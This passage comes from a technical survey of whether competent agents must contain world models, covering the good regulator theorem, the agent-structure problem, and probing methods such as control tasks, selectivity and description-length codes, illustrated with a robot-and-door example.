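| Recurrent, sees states and actions | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.48 |

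On the first visit to the fork, the probe scored 0.48 for every agent, because there was no evidence yet of whether the controls were swapped. Once an agent had tried an arm and come back, the probe was almost perfect for every agent with a memory. It was always right for the recurrent agent that saw its own actions, but that agent failed in 22% of its episodes, and another agent succeeded more often.

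ForkWorld doesn't quite test the theorems, because no agent that has to discover the controls for itself can meet their conditions. The first theorem compares the agent with a policy that takes the correct arm at once. An agent that tries one arm and turns back if it was wrong can succeed in every episode, but a wrong turn lowers its value by about 0.04, which is already too much for the theorem to apply. The second theorem's condition fails on the first visit, when the agent would have to predict opposite results for the same action from the same memory. The theorems therefore don't guarantee the high probe accuracy on later visits, which is a finding about how these networks store what they have learned.

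### Some decoder exists, but it may not be linear

If an agent's memory is in different states after two histories, some function of the memory can distinguish them. The agent's own policy is an example, since it maps the two memory states to different actions. But neither paper limits how complicated the function may be. To prove that a decoder of the dynamics exists, *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* assigns to each memory state the true transition probabilities of some history that leads to it. This decoder is in effect a lookup table, and constructing it requires already knowing the environment's dynamics.

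ForkWorld shows how a linear probe could fail on a perfectly competent agent. At the fork, the agent should press the button its goal names if the controls are normal, and the opposite button if they are swapped. A network's last layer could hold just two numbers, one for the goal and one for the chosen button. The controls are normal exactly when the two agree, so a linear probe could not detect whether they are swapped, for the same reason as in the earlier door example with two activations. The trained agents happened to store this information in a form that is easier for a linear probe to read. "Probe accuracy, probe capacity and control tasks" discusses other reasons a linear probe can miss a variable.

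Under the theorems, any difference between two memories also counts, however small. Activations are real numbers, so a trained network will rarely be in exactly the same internal state after two different histories, even when it doesn't use the difference. Such a difference is therefore easy to find in a network, but a competent agent must also act on it.

Nayebi calls a memory minimal if it differs only between histories that call for different confident bets. He proves that if two agents have minimal memories and regret approaching zero, and the evaluation includes a decisive bet for every distinction that matters, then each state of one agent's memory corresponds to exactly one state of the other's. This correspondence can be arbitrary, so a linear probe that works on one agent might fail on the other. Nayebi has to assume minimality because competence doesn't guarantee it. An agent can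 remember useless details without betting any worse.

A verbatim log is the least minimal memory. A robot in the dark hallway could store "push, moved, push, nothing" and add to the list at every step. The log is different for every history, so it satisfies the memory theorem, but it contains no prediction and no statement that the door is open. The robot can work out its answer from the log after it learns what the bet is, and then discard the intermediate steps. A powerful probe trained on the log could also infer that the door is open, but the inference would happen in the probe.

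The ForkWorld agent whose memory is a short log of its last three observations and last two actions is close to this case. It had the highest success rate of the agents that had to find out about the controls themselves. The researchers probed its last hidden layer, where the network had already processed the log. For such an agent, the input in Li and colleagues' test for a learned world model is the whole log, not just the latest observation.

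### The good regulator theorem

Claims that competence requires a model long predate neural network agents. Conant and Ashby (1970) studied regulators, devices that keep a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat does with a room. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, they concluded that good regulation requires making a model.

Conant and Ashby's theorem is narrower than its title. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) explains that the theorem covers only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. "Model" here means that the regulator's behaviour corresponds to the system's, like a coarser copy of it. The robot that reverses the door's position is a model in this sense because its actions mirror the state of the door, even if the robot is nothing more than a switch on the door frame wired to a motor.

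John Wentworth wrote in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that the original good regulator paper might have "the most misleading title and summary" he had seen on a mathematics paper. Making a model usually means reconstructing a system's variables from data, which a good regulator need not do. Wentworth proposed an information bottleneck as a condition under which it must. If an agent has to compress its observations before learning which decision they will inform, the smallest memory that still allows optimal decisions is a model of the system. Like Nayebi's result on matching memories, this one depends on the memory being minimal.

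Virgo and colleagues repair the theorem another way, by changing what counts as having a model. An observer chooses a set of acceptable joint states of agent and environment, then finds a subset R that the pair never leaves. The observer interprets an agent in state x as believing that the environment is in one of the states that R pairs with x. They prove that these attributed beliefs update consistently as the agent acts and observes, so every good regulator has a model in this sense, however simple or complex the regulator is.

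But the model may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which keeps a door open and has only one internal state. An observer can interpret the doorstop as always believing that the door is in one of the positions it permits. A detective, whose internal state changes with each clue, is at the other extreme. Virgo and colleagues say that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent. A probe would find nothing in a doorstop, and this would not contradict their theorem.

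### A model as a separate component

Wentworth wants a theorem that doorstops and wired switches do not satisfy. In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), he discusses the hypothesis that any system which robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small range of outcomes very likely contains a world model and a search process. He gives the good regulator theorem "zero credit" towards proving this, because it shows only that a system behaves as if it had a model. A test based only on behaviour gives the same result for any two systems that behave identically, even if their internal structures differ.

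In Wentworth's account, the world model is a distinct part of the system with a limited interface, through which it receives observations and queries from the search process. The search process is another distinct part, which receives a goal and returns a plan. It need not try every action in turn. Wentworth defines the boundaries statistically. Apart from random noise, any information that passes between a component and the rest of the system must go through the component's interface.

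Suppose a robot has a component that takes the input "door shut, push" and returns "open with probability 0.7". The robot's planner uses this component both to plan how to open the door and to choose between the door and the side corridor. If an engineer changed the 0.7 to 0.1, every plan involving the door would change accordingly. Neither the verbatim log nor the list of rules that won every bet in the previous section has such a component.

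None of the theorems discussed so far establishes a component of this kind. Wentworth would also reject any proof that applies only when the agent sees the complete state, since real agents don't. Nayebi's theorems allow for hidden states, and one of them concerns what he calls informational modularity. If an evaluation contains separate groups of bets, some about doors and others about lifts, an agent with low regret must have a memory that distinguishes the relevant histories within each group. But a single list of numbers that mixes information about doors and lifts can do that for both groups, so the result doesn't imply separate components.

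At the AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, Alex Altair led a group that tried to make the hypothesis precise. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024), he divides an agent into a world model, a planning module and a representation of its values. The group imagined running every possible policy in a wide range of environments and keeping only the ones that perform well, and asked whether those policies would have this structure.

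The range of environments has to be wide because simple tasks have simple solutions. If all the environments are mazes without loops, an agent can always get out by following the left-hand wall, without a model or a plan.

Even in varied environments, a lookup table can reproduce the behavior of any policy that performs well. Altair suggests two ways to exclude tables. One is to limit the length of the policy's description. A table needs a row for every sequence of observations. The robot in the dark feels either movement or nothing at each step, so its table needs about a thousand rows for sequences of 10 steps and about 10¹⁵ for sequences of 50. A short program that keeps track of the door stays the same length however long the robot runs. Alfred Harwood, a member of the group, showed in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025) that even with the most efficient encoding, a table keeps growing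 with the number of its entries.

The other way is to require robustness. A finite table has no rows for situations its maker did not foresee, so it will eventually fail as new environments are added, whereas an agent with a model may generalise.

Altair hopes for a theorem that gives the minimum amount of agent structure a policy must have, based on its description length, running time and performance. Ruling out lookup tables would not be enough to prove such a theorem, because many short and robust programs might have some other structure.

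### An agent that never stores its model

Alex Flint described one such program in a comment on Wentworth's post. It starts with an arbitrary plan and repeats three steps:

1. Draw a few possible world models at random.
2. Score each one by how well it fits the data.
3. Adjust the plan slightly in the direction that each model recommends, in proportion to its score.

Suppose the robot has pushed the shut door ten times and it has opened seven times. The robot must now choose between the door and the corridor that is clear 60% of the time. It draws candidate values for the chance that pushing works. If it weights each candidate by the probability that candidate gives to its data, 70% gets more than twice the weight of 50% and about 340 times the weight of 20%. Candidates above 60% move the plan towards the door, and those below move it towards the corridor. The robot then discards the candidates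 and draws new ones. After enough rounds, its plan should match that of a robot which first estimated the chance and then planned with the estimate.

Flint's agent never stores a best model or a distribution over possible models. A probe of its activations in the middle of a round would find a few random candidate models. The agent does keep a record of past pushes, so it has a history-distinguishing memory, and a probe could calculate from that record that pushing works about 70% of the time. But the agent has no separate component that represents this success rate for the planner to query.

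Flint concluded that for any agent that neatly separates modelling from planning, there is another that reaches the same plan without that separation. If he is right, good performance alone does not guarantee that an agent has separate components for modelling and planning.

Flint's agent doesn't refute Wentworth's hypothesis, which is about what is likely rather than what is possible. Flint acknowledged that the agent generally needs more computation, and he thought it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient agents must keep modelling and planning separate. Wentworth also requires a disproof to work for every realistic way of formalising the claim, while a proof needs only one. A limit on computation might exclude Flint's agent, as a limit on description length excludes tables, but nobody has shown that it would.

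The claim that competent agents have a separable model component is thus an informal conjecture. Altair says that his group doesn't yet have even a conjecture in the mathematical sense, because it hasn't defined most of the terms. In March 2026, LessWrong's topic page *Agent-Structure Problem* still presented the question as open.

The prediction that competent agents contain world models could therefore refer to any of three claims, and a successful probe means something different for each.

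| Reading | What it asserts | Is it proved? | What a successful probe would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-encoded model | An observer can calculate the transition function from the agent's choices. | Yes, for agents that do well on many long goals in suitable environments. | Evidence that the network's activations also carry the dynamics during a run, if the probe predicts dynamics. The theorems don't require this. |
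| History-distinguishing memory | The agent's internal state differs between histories that call for different decisions. | Yes, if the agent has low regret on bets or goals that depend on the difference. | The location of the information, and the fact that a simple probe can read it. For a competent agent, the theorems already guarantee that the information is present. |
| Separable model component | A distinct part of the agent represents the world, and the planning process queries it. | No. It is a conjecture without a precise statement. | Evidence that the network has information such a component would need. A probe cannot show that the component has a boundary or that planning uses it. |

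## Probe accuracy, probe capacity and control tasks

Suppose a probe on the robot's activations correctly classifies the door as open or closed in 95% of held-out recordings. If the door is open in 94% of them, always predicting "open", regardless of the activations, would be almost as accurate. Even if the door is open in half of them, the probe's accuracy depends on the type of probe and the number of labelled examples as well as on the network. Most methods for separating these influences come from a debate in 2019 and 2020 among researchers probing language models for grammar.

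### What an unrestricted probe measures

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treated probing as a way to estimate a quantity from information theory. The entropy H(T) of a fact T is the uncertainty about it in bits. A door that is equally likely to be open or shut has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between the fact and the activations R is the amount by which knowing the activations reduces that uncertainty:

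I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

A probe that assigns probability q to the correct answer has a loss of −log₂ q bits. Its average loss can't be lower than H(T | R), so H(T) minus the average loss is a lower bound on the mutual information between T and R. A probe with a lower average loss gives a tighter bound. Pimentel and colleagues therefore argued that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can find, however complicated.

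But a network computes its activations from its input S, and computation cannot add information about the outside world. This is the data-processing inequality:

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).

If a network never turns two different inputs into the same activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about any property of the input as the input itself does. Pimentel and colleagues argued that BERT, a language model whose activations are long lists of real numbers, almost certainly meets this condition. A perfect probe could then extract as much information about a sentence's grammar from BERT's activations as from the sentence itself, so we could learn nothing about BERT from the probe's score.

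The robot's unreliable door sensor is a small example. It detects 60% of open doors and 80% of shut ones. If open and shut are equally likely and the robot has taken a single reading, the best possible guess is right 70% of the time, and the reading carries about 0.12 bits of information about the door. No probe on any layer can do better. A probe that scores 70% has therefore recovered everything the reading reveals about the door, and a higher score, such as 90%, must come from something else, such as recordings in which the door was usually shut.

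For an agent with memory, S is the whole history of observations and actions. If the agent is competent, an unrestricted probe is even less informative, because it could only confirm what the memory theorems already guarantee.

Pimentel and colleagues found that real probes are imperfect when they tried to follow their own advice. They probed BERT for parts of speech in eleven languages, training 50 neural networks for each estimate and keeping the best. Their baseline was fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. In English, BERT provided 0.16 bits more information than fastText, out of a total entropy of 3.61 bits. In six of the languages, the estimated gain was negative. The true gain can't be negative, because a word's identity, and so its fastText vector, can in principle be computed from BERT's activations. The probes had failed to extract all the information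 with the data they had. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should define and measure how easy information is to extract.

### Information that a limited probe can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues had just proposed such a definition in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). They illustrate it with intercepted coded messages. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could work out the plans from them, but they are useless to anyone else.

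Let 𝒱 be a set of permitted probes, such as all linear ones. Xu and colleagues define H_𝒱(T | R) as the lowest average loss that any probe in 𝒱 can achieve when it sees the activations, and H_𝒱(T) as the lowest it can achieve without them. The usable information is the difference:

I_𝒱(R → T) = H_𝒱(T) − H_𝒱(T | R).

If 𝒱 contains every possible probe, this is ordinary mutual information. If 𝒱 contains only linear regressions with a fixed amount of noise, it is R² multiplied by the variance of the target. Zhang's R² scores for the ball in Breakout are therefore estimates of linearly usable information. The true value is never negative, because a probe can always ignore its input. Zhang's score of −1.31 for the raw pixels means that a probe fitted to a limited number of frames did worse on new frames than predicting the average position would have.

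Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase as a network processes its input. Decoding the message makes it usable, and so does turning pixels into a number for the ball's position. A limited probe can therefore detect that the network has made information more usable, which an unrestricted probe can't. But the result depends on the choice of 𝒱. Linear probes are a reasonable choice because each unit in the next layer of a typical network starts by taking a weighted sum of the activations, just as a linear probe does. However, the network may have several more layers, which together can compute much more than a weighted sum.

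How much information a probe finds also depends on how many labelled examples it gets. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) measures how much the activations help a learner that starts with no idea how they relate to the fact and then sees N examples. This amount is zero with no examples. As N grows, it approaches the usable information, or the full mutual information if the learner is flexible enough. With very little data, the learner did worse using BERT's high-dimensional activations than it would have done ignoring them, because it found patterns that were not there.

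### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, combined a probe's accuracy and the effort needed to reach it in one number. Suppose Alice has the activations and labels for n recordings, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. With K possible labels and no probe, she needs n log₂ K bits. If both of them already had a probe p, she would need only

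−Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where xᵢ is the i-th set of activations and yᵢ its label. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the total must include the cost of giving it to him.

In what Voita and Titov call the online code, Alice avoids sending the probe by letting Bob train it himself. She sends the first t₁ labels without a probe. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and she uses it to send the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until the last label. The total is

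t₁ log₂ K − Σⱼ log₂ pⱼ(block j + 1),

where pⱼ is the probe trained on the first j blocks.

Suppose we send the labels for 1,000 recordings of the door in blocks that end at the 10th, 500th and 1,000th label. If the door is so easy to read that a probe trained on ten labels gives the right answer a probability of 0.95, each later label takes 0.074 bits, and the total is about 83 bits. If a probe for another network learns nothing from ten labels but is equally good after 500, the total is about 537 bits. The two probes have the same accuracy after training on all the data.

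Alice can also send the probe's weights directly. In this version, the variational code, the length is

KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[ Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) ].

Here θ stands for the probe's weights, α is a distribution over them that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, and β is the distribution that Alice gets by training. The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the weights no more precisely than the predictions require, so a simple probe takes few bits to send. The second is the average number of bits needed to send the labels.

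Voita and Titov applied both codes to ELMo, a language model from 2018, and to a copy whose layers above the word vectors had random weights. Probes for parts of speech reached 97.8% accuracy on the first layer of the trained model and 95.7% on the same layer of the random one. Accuracy differed by only about two percentage points, but the online code was about 50% longer for the random model, at 294 kilobits compared with 192.

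### When a linear probe misses what the network can compute

These measures penalise complicated probes, which creates the opposite risk that a simple probe will miss what the agent needs, as in the earlier door example with two activations. A version of that example with two stored bits shows how much a simple probe can miss.

Suppose the robot has its back to the door and remembers two bits. The first, a, is 1 if the door was open when the robot arrived. The second, b, is 1 if the robot has since heard the door change position an odd number of times. The door is now open exactly when the two bits differ. The robot's goal is to reverse the door's position, so it must pull if a and b differ and push if they are the same.

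A linear probe computes a score s = w₁a + w₂b + c and answers "open" if the score is positive. To be right in all four cases, it needs positive scores for (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not for (0, 0) and (1, 1). That is impossible, because the first two scores and the last two have the same sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2c. At least one answer must be wrong. The probe s = a + b − ½ gets the other three right:

| a | b | Door now | Score | Probe's answer |
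|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Shut | −0.5 | Shut |
| 0 | 1 | Open | 0.5 | Open |
| 1 | 0 | Open | 0.5 | Open |
| 1 | 1 | Shut | 1.5 | Open (wrong) |

If the four cases are equally common, a linear probe can thus be right at most 75% of the time. The usual fitting procedure does worse, because average loss is lowest when all the weights are zero and the probe gives "open" a probability of ½ every time. The linearly usable information about the door is therefore 0 bits, although the mutual information is 1 bit.

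The robot can still act perfectly. Its next layer needs only two units, one computing max(0, a − b) and the other max(0, b − a). Their sum is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they don't, so a linear probe on that layer would be right every time. *On the Origin of Deep Learning* (2017) recounts that Minsky and Papert pointed out in 1969 that a single linear unit cannot compute whether two inputs differ.

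The linear probe's failure on the earlier layer is correct in one sense, because the network hasn't yet combined the two bits there. Probing the later layers as well would reveal the door's position. But "the door is open" and "pull" always coincide for a robot with this goal, so a probe on a late layer may be decoding the chosen action instead of the state of the door. A researcher can separate the two by also giving the robot a goal for which the same state requires a different action.

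Linear probes can also fail on information stored in other ways. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a case where two rare events share one activation, which goes up for the first event and down for the second. A linear probe for either event has an R² of at most ½, no matter how rare the events are. A probe that reads positive values as the first event and negative values as the second is wrong only when both happen at once. If each event has a probability of 5%, this probe's R² is about 0.95.

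Linear probes can often read more from trained networks than the two-bit example suggests. *Compressed Computation* (2025) cites an observation by Marks that a linear probe can commonly read from a language model's activations whether two features differ. When a network has many activations, some may respond to combinations of features, and a weighted sum of those can give the answer. In the small network that *Compressed Computation* analyses, the largest weight needed to read whether two inputs differ was about 13, compared with 4 for reading one of the inputs. Probe training usually penalises large weights, so a probe would tend to find the single input first.

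### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a direct test of how much a probe can learn by itself. They too used ELMo, whose activations for a word depend on the surrounding sentence. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech from 45 categories.

For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random category, drawn with the same frequencies as the real ones, and used it wherever the word occurred. If "door" happened to get "adverb", it was an adverb in every sentence. ELMo could not have learned these labels, since Hewitt and Liang made them up afterwards. A probe can predict them only by recognising each word from its activations and memorising the label that goes with it. It can't know the label of a word that was missing from its training data, which sets a ceiling on its accuracy. They then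 define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

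The first three probes are almost equally good at the real task, but the ones with hidden layers can memorise arbitrary labels for most of the vocabulary. Their high scores could therefore come from memorising each word's usual category. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points and nearly quadrupled selectivity. Dropout, then the most popular way to limit a probe's capacity, didn't reliably improve selectivity.

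A more accurate probe can be less selective. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% and a simpler bilinear probe scored 89.0%. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The probe with the hidden layer scored 93.0% on the control, so its selectivity was −0.7, compared with 6.6 for the bilinear probe. Hewitt and Liang acknowledged that the simpler probe may be unable to extract some of ELMo's information about sentence structure, so the most selective probe isn't always the right choice.

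### Objections to selectivity

Pimentel and colleagues rejected the idea that a probe should be bad at memorising. The ideal solution to the control task is a lookup table that returns the label it has seen for each word and the most common label for new words. Selectivity therefore favours probes that cannot act as lookup tables, although knowing a language involves much memorising. They also objected that the control task removes ambiguity. The real category of "love" depends on the sentence, but the control task gives the word the same random category in every sentence, so it may be easier than the task it is meant to match. Finally, they saw no difference between a probe that learns a task from the activations and one that finds the answer in them.

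If the only question is whether the information is present, they are right. A researcher testing whether an agent's memory differs between two histories should use the best probe available. But a researcher who wants to know whether the robot has worked out the door's position needs to distinguish the robot's computation from the probe's, and an unrestricted probe cannot do that. The defence of memorising is also weaker here, because the researcher is asking what the robot has learned, and the probe's memory is not part of the robot.

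In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) probed GPT-2 by prompting it for a word's part of speech. They trained only a prefix, a sequence of artificial input vectors placed before the question, rather than a separate classifier. They compared this method with ordinary probes on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. Always guessing the most common category would score 12.58% on the real task and 6.58% on the control task.

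| Probe | Real task, trained GPT-2 (%) | Control task, trained GPT-2 (%) | Real task, random weights (%) | Control task, random weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Network with hidden layers | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

With random weights, prompting barely beat always guessing the most common category, which suggests that it learns very little by itself. But with the trained model it had the highest control-task accuracy of the three probes, 74.48%, which made it the least selective by Hewitt and Liang's measure. Li, Cotterell and Sachan explained this apparent contradiction by running the control task with random weights, where all three probes scored lower. Since changing the network changed the scores, control accuracy depends on how easily the probe can recognise each word from the activations,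 as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise.

The same effect appears in Hewitt and Liang's results. Their linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% vs. 97.2%), but its selectivity was higher (31.4 vs. 26.0). The whole gain in selectivity came from a lower score on the control task. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer. So selectivity can rise even when the information being probed for is no easier to extract.

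Description length avoids some of these problems. Voita and Titov repeated the control task with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. On ELMo's lowest layer, which contains only word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But the random labels took 302 kilobits to send, and the real ones took only 173. Across ten probe designs, accuracy on this layer was higher for the random labels or about the same for both in eight cases, while description length was always shorter for the real labels. The variational code also showed how large a probe each task needed. On the first layer above the word vectors, Voita and Titov's training procedure cut the two hidden layers to 55 and 35 units for the real labels, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

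Researchers still use selectivity despite the criticism. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) define linear decodability as selectivity in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* and track it for 12 linguistic properties across 19 training stages of two language models. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting control tasks, using the simplest adequate probe, showing the trend across layers and checking that the results hold across random seeds and data splits.

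### Controls that match the likely shortcut

Word identity is the obvious shortcut for a probe of grammar, but probes in other settings may have different shortcuts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (November 2026), Mehrafarin and Konstas built their controls around position in a sequence. They had two language models solve problems step by step and saved the activations at each step. They then copied each set of activations into a run in which the model had to answer at once, and labelled the set "recovering" if that run gave the right answer. They used a linear probe to predict the label.

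Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore do well by detecting only an activation's position in the reasoning. Mehrafarin and Konstas used two controls for this. The first gives all activations at the same position one random label, so the probe has to identify positions, as Hewitt and Liang's had to identify words. The second shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which keeps each position's true success rate but removes the link between labels and particular questions.

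They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. Averaged over 25 sets of problems, the results for LLaMA 3.1 8B were:

| Labels | AUROC | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.221 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.284 |

Position alone thus explains only a small part of the probe's success. The controls also showed that the probe for the other model, Qwen 2.5 7B, failed on one set of problems about causal judgement, where it scored 0.52 and its selectivity was −0.02 against the first control and 0.04 against the second.

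Other studies from 2026 adapt the idea to their own data. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles whole sequences of labels between inputs, so that the control labels change over time as the real ones do. On a parity task, the control probes averaged between 49.8% and 50.2%, where 50% is the baseline, and the real probes scored at least 99.97%. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) probes robot policies for a value-like label, roughly how well an attempt is going. It tests whether the probe ranks the better of two moments higher, and compares only moments from the same task and time step, so the probe can't succeed by identifying the task or the time step.

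Some controls are much weaker. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) reports each probe's error relative to that of a control probe trained on shuffled targets. The control takes the true state as input and is the same for every network, so it can't show how easily a particular network's activations let a probe exploit a shortcut. The shuffled targets are unrelated to the input, so the control can do little better on new data than guess the average, and beating it shows only that the probe has learned something.

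### Controls for probing an agent

Suppose the robot moves around a floor of 64 square cells, with a wall across the middle and the door in the wall. A researcher wants to know whether the robot's activations record if the door is open when it is out of view. A probe could guess this from the robot's location, because the robot can't reach the far side unless the door has been open. Suppose the door is open in 90% of the recordings from the far side and 20% of those from the near side, and the robot spends half of its time on each. A probe that used only which side the robot was on would be right 85% of the time.

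Four controls cover most of the alternatives:

| Control | What the researcher does | What a clear gap or a good score rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary labels for cells | Gives each cell a random label, "open" or "shut", and trains the same type of probe to predict it | The probe succeeded by recognising cells and memorising a label for each |
| Untrained network | Feeds the same recordings to a network of the same shape with random weights, and probes that | The network's shape and its input were enough, without any training |
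| Raw observations | Trains the same type of probe directly on what the robot observed | The network only passed on something that was already easy to read |
| Held-out layouts | Tests the probe on floor plans that were not in its training data | The probe learned coincidences of particular floor plans |

The control with arbitrary labels is vulnerable to the problem that Li, Cotterell and Sachan identified. If the network has a separate activation for each cell, a linear probe can give each one its own weight and predict all 64 random labels perfectly. Its selectivity would be zero at best, even if another activation recorded the door without error. If the network stores the robot's location as two coordinates, a linear probe can only divide the floor with a straight line, and it will do little better than chance on random labels. Both networks contain the same information about the door,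 but the probe's selectivity is much higher in the second. Low selectivity therefore doesn't show whether a probe has memorised its labels, although high selectivity is good evidence that it hasn't.

A better control for the location shortcut, following the second design of Mehrafarin and Konstas, is to shuffle the true door labels among recordings from the same cell. In the example above, a probe trained on the shuffled labels can reach at most 85%, so a score of 95% on the real labels would show that the activations contain information about the door that the robot's location doesn't provide.

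An untrained network can be a demanding baseline. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe reached 96.3% on an untrained network that processed ELMo's word vectors, 0.3 points below its score on ELMo's second layer. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo's second layer. For GPT-2, by contrast, random weights cut a linear probe's accuracy from 89.56% to 38.84%. An untrained recurrent network also mixes past observations into its current state, so a probe of that state might detect a door that the robot saw two steps earlier. The comparison must use the same recordings for both networks, because a robot with random weights would move differently and might never reach the door.

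The baseline of raw observations has a formal counterpart in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), which measures how much usable information a representation adds beyond some other variable. If W is what the robot observed, this is

H_𝒱(T | W) − H_𝒱(T | W, R).

For a door that the robot can see, W may already contain everything a linear probe needs, as it did for the paddle in Breakout. For a door that the robot saw earlier, W has to include the earlier observations, because a probe on the latest camera image alone would fail, and the researcher might then credit the network with an inference when it had only stored an old image. If the probe does better on the activations than on the full history, the network has made the information easier to use. The section "Decoding the state of the world versus its dynamics" discusses whether that is enough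 to call the result a learned world model.

Held-out layouts test whether the probe has found a general code for "open". Marks's observation shows how a probe can fail this test. Suppose the hall light was off in every training recording. Then "the door is open" and "either the door is open or the light is on, but not both" match on every recording, and a probe may learn either. A probe that learned the second will be wrong whenever the light is on. Probes can also partly succeed. When Mehrafarin and Konstas tested their LLaMA probes on types of problem that weren't in the training data, the average AUROC fell from 0.836 to 0.663, but it stayed above chance for 587 of 600 pairs of tasks. The probes had found something shared between tasks and something specific to each.

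A probe may also fail on new layouts because the robot gets lost there. The robot's activations may then no longer record the door, and the probe's failure isn't evidence about the familiar layouts. The researcher therefore has to check that the robot still navigates the new layouts competently. The control with arbitrary labels doesn't work on new layouts, because the probe can't predict the new cells' random labels from what it learned about the old cells.

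None of these controls shows that the robot uses the information, because testing for use requires an intervention. The researcher calculates every score from recorded observations, activations and labels, so deleting the part of the network that turns those activations into a push or a pull would not change any score on the same recordings.

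## Decoding the state of the world versus its dynamics

A probe that passes all of these controls gives good evidence that the robot's activations record whether the door is open. The door's position is part of the state, whereas the theorem of Richens and colleagues concerns the transition function. Researchers who probe networks often call a representation of the state alone a world model. *From Tokens to States* (2026), for example, presents a network trained on moves from the board game Othello as the cleanest demonstration of a world model, because a linear probe can read the board from its activations with over 99% accuracy.

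### A world model as a simplified state

Li and colleagues give this usage a precise definition. It has four ingredients, which for the robot are:

- the world W, here the actual hallway
- the input X, here the camera image, which an observation function α produces from the world
- the activations Z of some layer, which the first part of the network, f₁, computes from the input, and which the rest of the network, f₂, turns into the output Y
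- the model M, a simplified version of the world, here just "open" or "shut"

There are two routes from the world to M. A person can look at the hallway and write down "open" or "shut", which is a function φ from W to M. Alternatively, the camera takes a picture, the network processes it, and a probe g reads the answer from the activations. The layer contains the world model M if both routes always lead to the same answer:

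φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α,

where the functions on the right apply from right to left. Mathematicians say that the diagram of these functions commutes. In practice, approximate agreement is enough. Li and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot vacuum cleaner, for which M is the robot's position on a floor plan of the living room.

Without a restriction, every network would contain a world model, because one could choose any function g and define φ as whatever g returns. Li and colleagues therefore require both functions to be simple. The probe g might have to be linear, or to read a single activation. If the world is too messy for φ to have a formula, they suggest using a φ that a person can describe or a human labeller can compute quickly.

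Three more conditions exclude trivial cases:

| Condition | What it requires | A robot that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | No equally simple function reads M directly from the input. | One that gets the door's state from a switch on the frame |
| Emergent | No equally simple function reads M from the output. | One whose task is to announce whether the door is open |
| Causal | M determines some aspect of the output, and that aspect varies. | One that always pushes |

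A model can fail the first condition even when each input on its own looks uninformative. Suppose n numbers describe the state of a smoothly changing system, and a sensor records only one quantity. A theorem by Floris Takens implies that 2n + 1 successive readings generally contain a smoothly distorted copy of the whole state. A network that receives such a series may seem to have reconstructed the state when its input already contained that reconstruction.

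The other two conditions, that the model is causal and that it is emergent, can conflict. For the robot that reverses the door's position, the door's state determines every action, so a model of that state is causal. But the action also reveals the state, so the model is not emergent. If the robot sometimes has the goal of leaving the door as it is, a push no longer reveals the state. A model of both the door's state and the current goal is then causal and emergent.

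### Where the two definitions disagree

Because Li and colleagues leave aside the effects of actions, a robot can satisfy all their conditions without any information about how often pushing works. A learned simulator such as DIAMOND is meant to approximate the transition function, but Li and colleagues note that such a network doesn't necessarily contain a world model in their sense.

They also deny a model to a program that predicts tic-tac-toe positions perfectly from a lookup table. They would deny one to the list of rules that won every bet in "What can be recovered from a competent agent's choices" too, although the algorithm of Richens and colleagues recovers an estimate of 0.65 from that list.

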